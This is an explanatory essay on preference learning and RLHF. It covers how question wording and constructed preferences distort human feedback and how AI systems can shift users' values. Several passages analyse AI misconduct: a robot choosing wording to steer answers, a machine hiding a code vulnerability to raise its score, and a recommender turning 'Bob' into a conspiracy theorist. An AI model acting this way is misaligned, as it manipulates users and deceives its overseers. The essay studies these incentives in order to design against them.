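Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has one chance in a thousand of paying 100. Ann buys one and wins, and Ben keeps his money. Ann ends up 99 better off, but buying the ticket was a mistake because a ticket loses 0.9 on average. Ann had the better outcome and Ben made the better decision, so "Who did better?" has two reasonable answers.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, use a lottery to explain how two common models of human preference differ. The *partial return* model, which is the usual one, assumes that people prefer the clip of behaviour with more reward. The *regret* model assumes that they prefer the clip whose actions fall least short of the best available. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the assumed model, whereas researchers usually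 respond to a mismatch by looking for a more realistic model.

Participants learned a game in which a vehicle gains points for reaching its destination and loses points for each move. Three groups of nine then compared pairs of short paths. One group answered the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?" Another answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which directs attention to partial return. The third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which directs attention to regret.

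The "outcomes" wording moved answers closer to the partial return model by a small but significant amount. The "decision-making" wording had an even smaller effect in the intended direction, which was not significant. Reward functions learned with either wording led to near-optimal play more often than one learned from the neutral question.

A second version of the game added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. Ten people answered each question. The researchers used "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to try to get people to consider both the points in a clip and the vehicle's prospects at the end. Answers didn't move significantly towards a model based on those two factors, but they did move significantly towards the regret model, which the researchers hadn't intended. The learned reward function still improved. The "decision-making"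 wording beat the neutral question only when there was plenty of data.

Stronger interventions had larger effects. Answers moved significantly towards either model when the screen showed each path's total points or regret, or when the experimenters trained people to calculate them. People trained to add up points followed the partial return model closely, but the reward functions learned from their answers performed comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think this is because such answers can leave the reward function underdetermined.

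### Measuring people or steering them

One can see these interventions as better measurement. Everyone had learned the same point values, and the wording changed only how they used them. Someone who understands the game can truthfully choose one path for its outcome and another for its decisions, so with a precise question they don't have to guess which to judge. The experimenters also knew the true reward function, so they could check whether the learned one had improved.

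They can also look like steering. Outside the laboratory nobody knows the true reward function, so a designer can check only whether the answers fit the model. The answers may fit because people have followed an instruction to ignore something they care about. The results from the trained group show that a good fit doesn't guarantee good learning, and the tunnel experiment shows that designers can misjudge how their wording affects people.

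The measurement reading fits these experiments better, because the participants' goal was fixed and known. It is much weaker if someone chooses the wording to get particular answers, as a machine could. Suppose the adult in the infant's house is undecided, and says "cook" 70% of the time if the robot mentions dinner but 40% of the time if it mentions the mud. After deducting for the walk, a robot that adopts whatever answer it hears expects 0.60 from asking about dinner and 0.45 from asking about the mud. It will therefore mention dinner because it expects a higher score, which is the same kind of reason it went to the infant.

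As in the heroin example, a robot has no such incentive if it accounts for how the question was worded when it interprets the answer. But this assumes that the adult already has a preference, and that the answer is evidence of it.

### Preferences that people form while answering

Sometimes a person may have no preference before someone asks. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on decades of psychology to argue that people often construct preferences when asked for them. In 1971, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option a higher numerical rating. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 that people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, such as a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate. The political scientist John Zaller proposed in 1992 that people hold many considerations about an issue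 and answer from whichever come to mind at the time.

This causes trouble for a robot that treats inconsistency as noise. Suppose the adult has six reasons to want cooking and four to want washing, and answers from whichever reason comes to mind. The adult says "cook" 60% of the time. A robot that assumes Boltzmann-rationality with β = 1 infers that cooking is better by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If mentioning mud in the question makes a reason for washing come to mind 70% of the time, the same robot infers that washing is better by about 0.85. Asking each version of the question a thousand times would make both estimates more precise, but they would still disagree.

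*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests that people who rate chatbot responses may construct their preferences too, particularly when a task is ambiguous or involves values. It also notes that people can reasonably weigh considerations differently in different contexts, so a change in their answers need not be a mistake. The adult may care more about mud when guests are coming, and a designer who averages the answers would lose that information.

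Asking can also affect what people do next. Asking people whether they intend to do something, such as vote, can make them more likely to do it, which psychologists call the *question-behaviour effect*. A robot that asks the adult about cooking and then watches to confirm the answer may partly be seeing the effect of its own question.

### What people learn from a question

People also draw conclusions about whoever is asking. In the dish-stacking example from Habibian and colleagues, the robot knows it should stack the plates but is unsure how high to carry them. The most informative question may compare a low movement that stacks the plates with a high one that doesn't. The answer helps the robot, but the person watching will probably think the robot still hasn't learned to stack.

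Habibian and colleagues model this inference by assuming that people expect a robot's questions to resemble what it has learned. The probability of question Q from a robot in state of knowledge z is

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − z‖²).

Here μ_Q and σ_Q are the average and spread of each feature across the movements in the question, and z contains the averages and spreads the robot would produce by acting on its current beliefs. Suppose the robot is certain that the stacking distance should be 0, and its estimate of the height has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. A question showing heights of 0.2 and 0.8, with both movements stacking correctly, matches these beliefs exactly and gets a weight of 1. If one movement misses the stack by a distance of 1, the average and spread of the stacking distance both become 0.5, and the weight falls to exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. Three such questions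 have a combined weight of about 0.22, so the person has more and more reason to think the robot is confused.

The robot can take this into account by choosing the question with the highest

information gain + λ × (the person's belief in the robot's true state of knowledge),

where λ sets how much weight the robot gives to keeping the person informed. Both parts matter. In simulations, questions chosen only for information gain told people no more about the robot's progress than random questions did. Questions chosen only to reveal its progress taught the robot no faster than random ones.

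In an online study, 50 people correctly identified which preferences a robot had learned just from seeing questions chosen to reveal them. Ten people then taught a real robot arm in person. They found questions that were both informative and revealing easier to answer than purely informative ones, but noticed no significant difference in how well the robot behaved at the end. Another ten people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready, which it usually was after two to four questions. They stopped after about six of the combined questions, but answered all twelve of the purely informative ones because they never felt confident enough to stop.

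One of these ten changed their preferences several times, so the experimenters couldn't tell when the robot was ready. Habibian and colleagues prove that their method moves towards purely revealing questions over time, but the proof assumes that preferences stay fixed. Their simulations also assume that what people infer about the robot doesn't affect their answers. A real teacher who thinks the robot can't stack plates might choose a movement because it stacks them, even if it carries them at the wrong height. Similarly, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that people who believe their answers will train a system sometimes override their own judgement to teach it the norms they want it to have.

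### When people misunderstand what they are judging

A request for feedback usually comes with something to judge, such as a video or a piece of code, and people can misread it. In an early experiment, evaluators watched a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to be grasping it, so they approved. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting the approval based on what the evaluators thought they saw. The approval then correctly shows that they value grasping the ball, rather than having the hand hover near it.

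In their model, a person's score for an item is

Σ (how strongly the person believes a feature is present) × (how much the person values that feature).

One of their examples concerns code that may contain a security vulnerability. Suppose the evaluator values working code at 3 and a vulnerability at −5. Blocks A and B both work, and both contain a vulnerability. The evaluator misses the vulnerability in block A and scores it 3, but notices the one in block B and scores it −2.

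If the learner has only block A and assumes that the evaluator saw everything, it will conclude that vulnerabilities do no harm. If it takes into account that the evaluator missed the flaw, the score gives it no information about vulnerabilities, and the feedback would fit even a reward function that favours them. Block B resolves this ambiguity because a visible flaw lowers the score of working code by 5. The learner can then apply that penalty to block A as well.

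Lang and Forré prove that this works in general if the evaluator's beliefs about the items cover enough combinations of features. A learner that knows what the evaluator's mistakes were can then recover the correct values from the mistaken feedback. Using these inferred values also removes a reason to hide flaws. A machine that maximises the evaluator's score gains 5 by concealing a vulnerability, but one that uses the inferred values counts the code as worth −2 whether or not the vulnerability is concealed.

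The method requires knowing what evaluators believe, which is hard, especially when the machine understands its work better than they do. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to build a belief model broad enough to include the true one, but they don't test this in their paper, which is theoretical. The method also requires the evaluator's values to be stable. It works for the code because the evaluator disliked vulnerabilities all along.

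### When the machine changes what someone wants

Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption of stable values. In their model, called a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, a person has a cognitive state θ, which can include preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function R_θ. When the machine takes an action a, the world changes from s to s′ and the person may change from θ to θ′, with probability

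T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

Each reward function can also assign values to moments when the person is in some other state. For example, a person who is sober now can have a view about what a friend should do when that person is drunk.

In one example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist for the next turn, and if it does nothing, he is his natural self. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions as follows.

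| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system acts for three turns. Doing nothing throughout scores 30 with natural Bob and −300 with influenced Bob. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout scores −300 with natural Bob and 300 with influenced Bob. No plan is best for both versions, so the designer has to choose which version's scores to use.

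One natural choice is to score each turn by what Bob wants at that moment. The first exposure scores −100, but Bob enjoys the next two, which score 100 each, for a total of 100. Doing nothing scores 30, so the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Over two turns, exposure would total 0 and doing nothing 20, so the system would leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who have two possible reward functions and whose change from one to the other is permanent. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than any available without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

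They compare this objective with seven others.

| Whose values count | What the system does with Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Shows him conspiracy theories | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Bob's at the end | Shows him conspiracy theories | Ignores what he wanted before |
| Bob's at the start | Nothing | Can lock in early values, good or bad |
| Those he would have had without the system | Nothing | Can still push people into lives they dislike |
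| Bob's at each moment, but they must develop as they would have without the system | Nothing | Rules out helpful influence too |
| Bob's now, ignoring all later turns | Nothing | Misses delayed harm, such as lost trust after clickbait |
| One version of Bob that the designer picks | Depends on the version | The designer must know which version is right |
| Every version, none of which may do worse than under inaction | Nothing | Often permits only inaction |

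Most of these objectives protect Bob if he starts in his natural state. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, scoring by his starting values would keep him one. Scoring only the present turn would do the same, because influenced Bob values another exposure at 100 and inaction at −100.

Doing nothing can also be the wrong choice. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want the nudge, but it would energise her, and she would then approve of it. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same numbers as Bob. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule that uses only these numbers has to treat them alike. A fuller description might show why one influence is acceptable and the other isn't, but someone would still have to decide which differences matter and include them for every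 situation the system might encounter.

Scoring each moment by Bob's current values and adding up the scores assumes that natural Bob and influenced Bob use the same scale. If they do, and their scores are correct, a defender of this method could argue that turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist really is best. But natural Bob could protect himself over ten turns by scoring an exposure below −800 instead of −100, and influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in response. Carroll and colleagues see no conclusive way to establish that the two versions' scores are comparable, so adding them up already involves a judgement about whose wishes matter.

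The argument that a correct Bayesian agent can't gain by steering assumed that the person's values were settled before the agent acted. In Bob's case, the facts at the start include what natural Bob wants and what influenced Bob would want, but they don't determine which version the system should serve. A designer can still give the system a fixed goal. Carroll and colleagues prove that any way of scoring a whole course of events can be rewritten as an ordinary reward function if the state includes the full history. But if that function scores each moment by the values Bob has at that moment, the system will change him, even if its learning process is uninfluenceable.

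These are toy examples, and they assume that the designer knows every reward function and has a sensible definition of doing nothing. Relaxing those assumptions would make the choice harder. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a complete theory of whose wishes count.

### How language models influence their users

Conversations can change people's values even when the system has no recommendation to promote. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. All three had the same instruction to act as a thinking partner, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them". Every conversation began with the same message to keep participants from leading the model to agree with them. The conversations still temporarily shifted participants' priorities towards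 personal concerns.

Even a temporary shift in someone's priorities can mislead a machine that is learning what they want. If the machine asks about their values straight after the conversation, it may record the temporary priorities and act on them long after they have faded. Asking again later would help, unless that question also followed a conversation of the same kind.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) followed people for longer. The experimenters asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes every day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics, and to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. Before the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues. Emotional support from the AI was better only for people who had chosen it, but it shifted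 preferences even among people who hadn't. The participants' later preferences therefore can't show whether the system should have offered the support, which is a milder form of Bob's problem.

Some influence is good, since teaching people often means changing their minds. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes a way to judge a chatbot's influence on political views. In a randomised experiment, people discussed one of twelve policy topics with one of six language models, while a control group talked to a model about travel. The researchers compared the changes in attitude with those from earlier deliberative polls, in which people discuss an issue with one another before giving their views again. If the two sets of changes are similar, the model has moved people in roughly the direction that public discussion would have. Designers can measure this similarity, but using it as a standard assumes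 that deliberation is a good way for people to change their minds.
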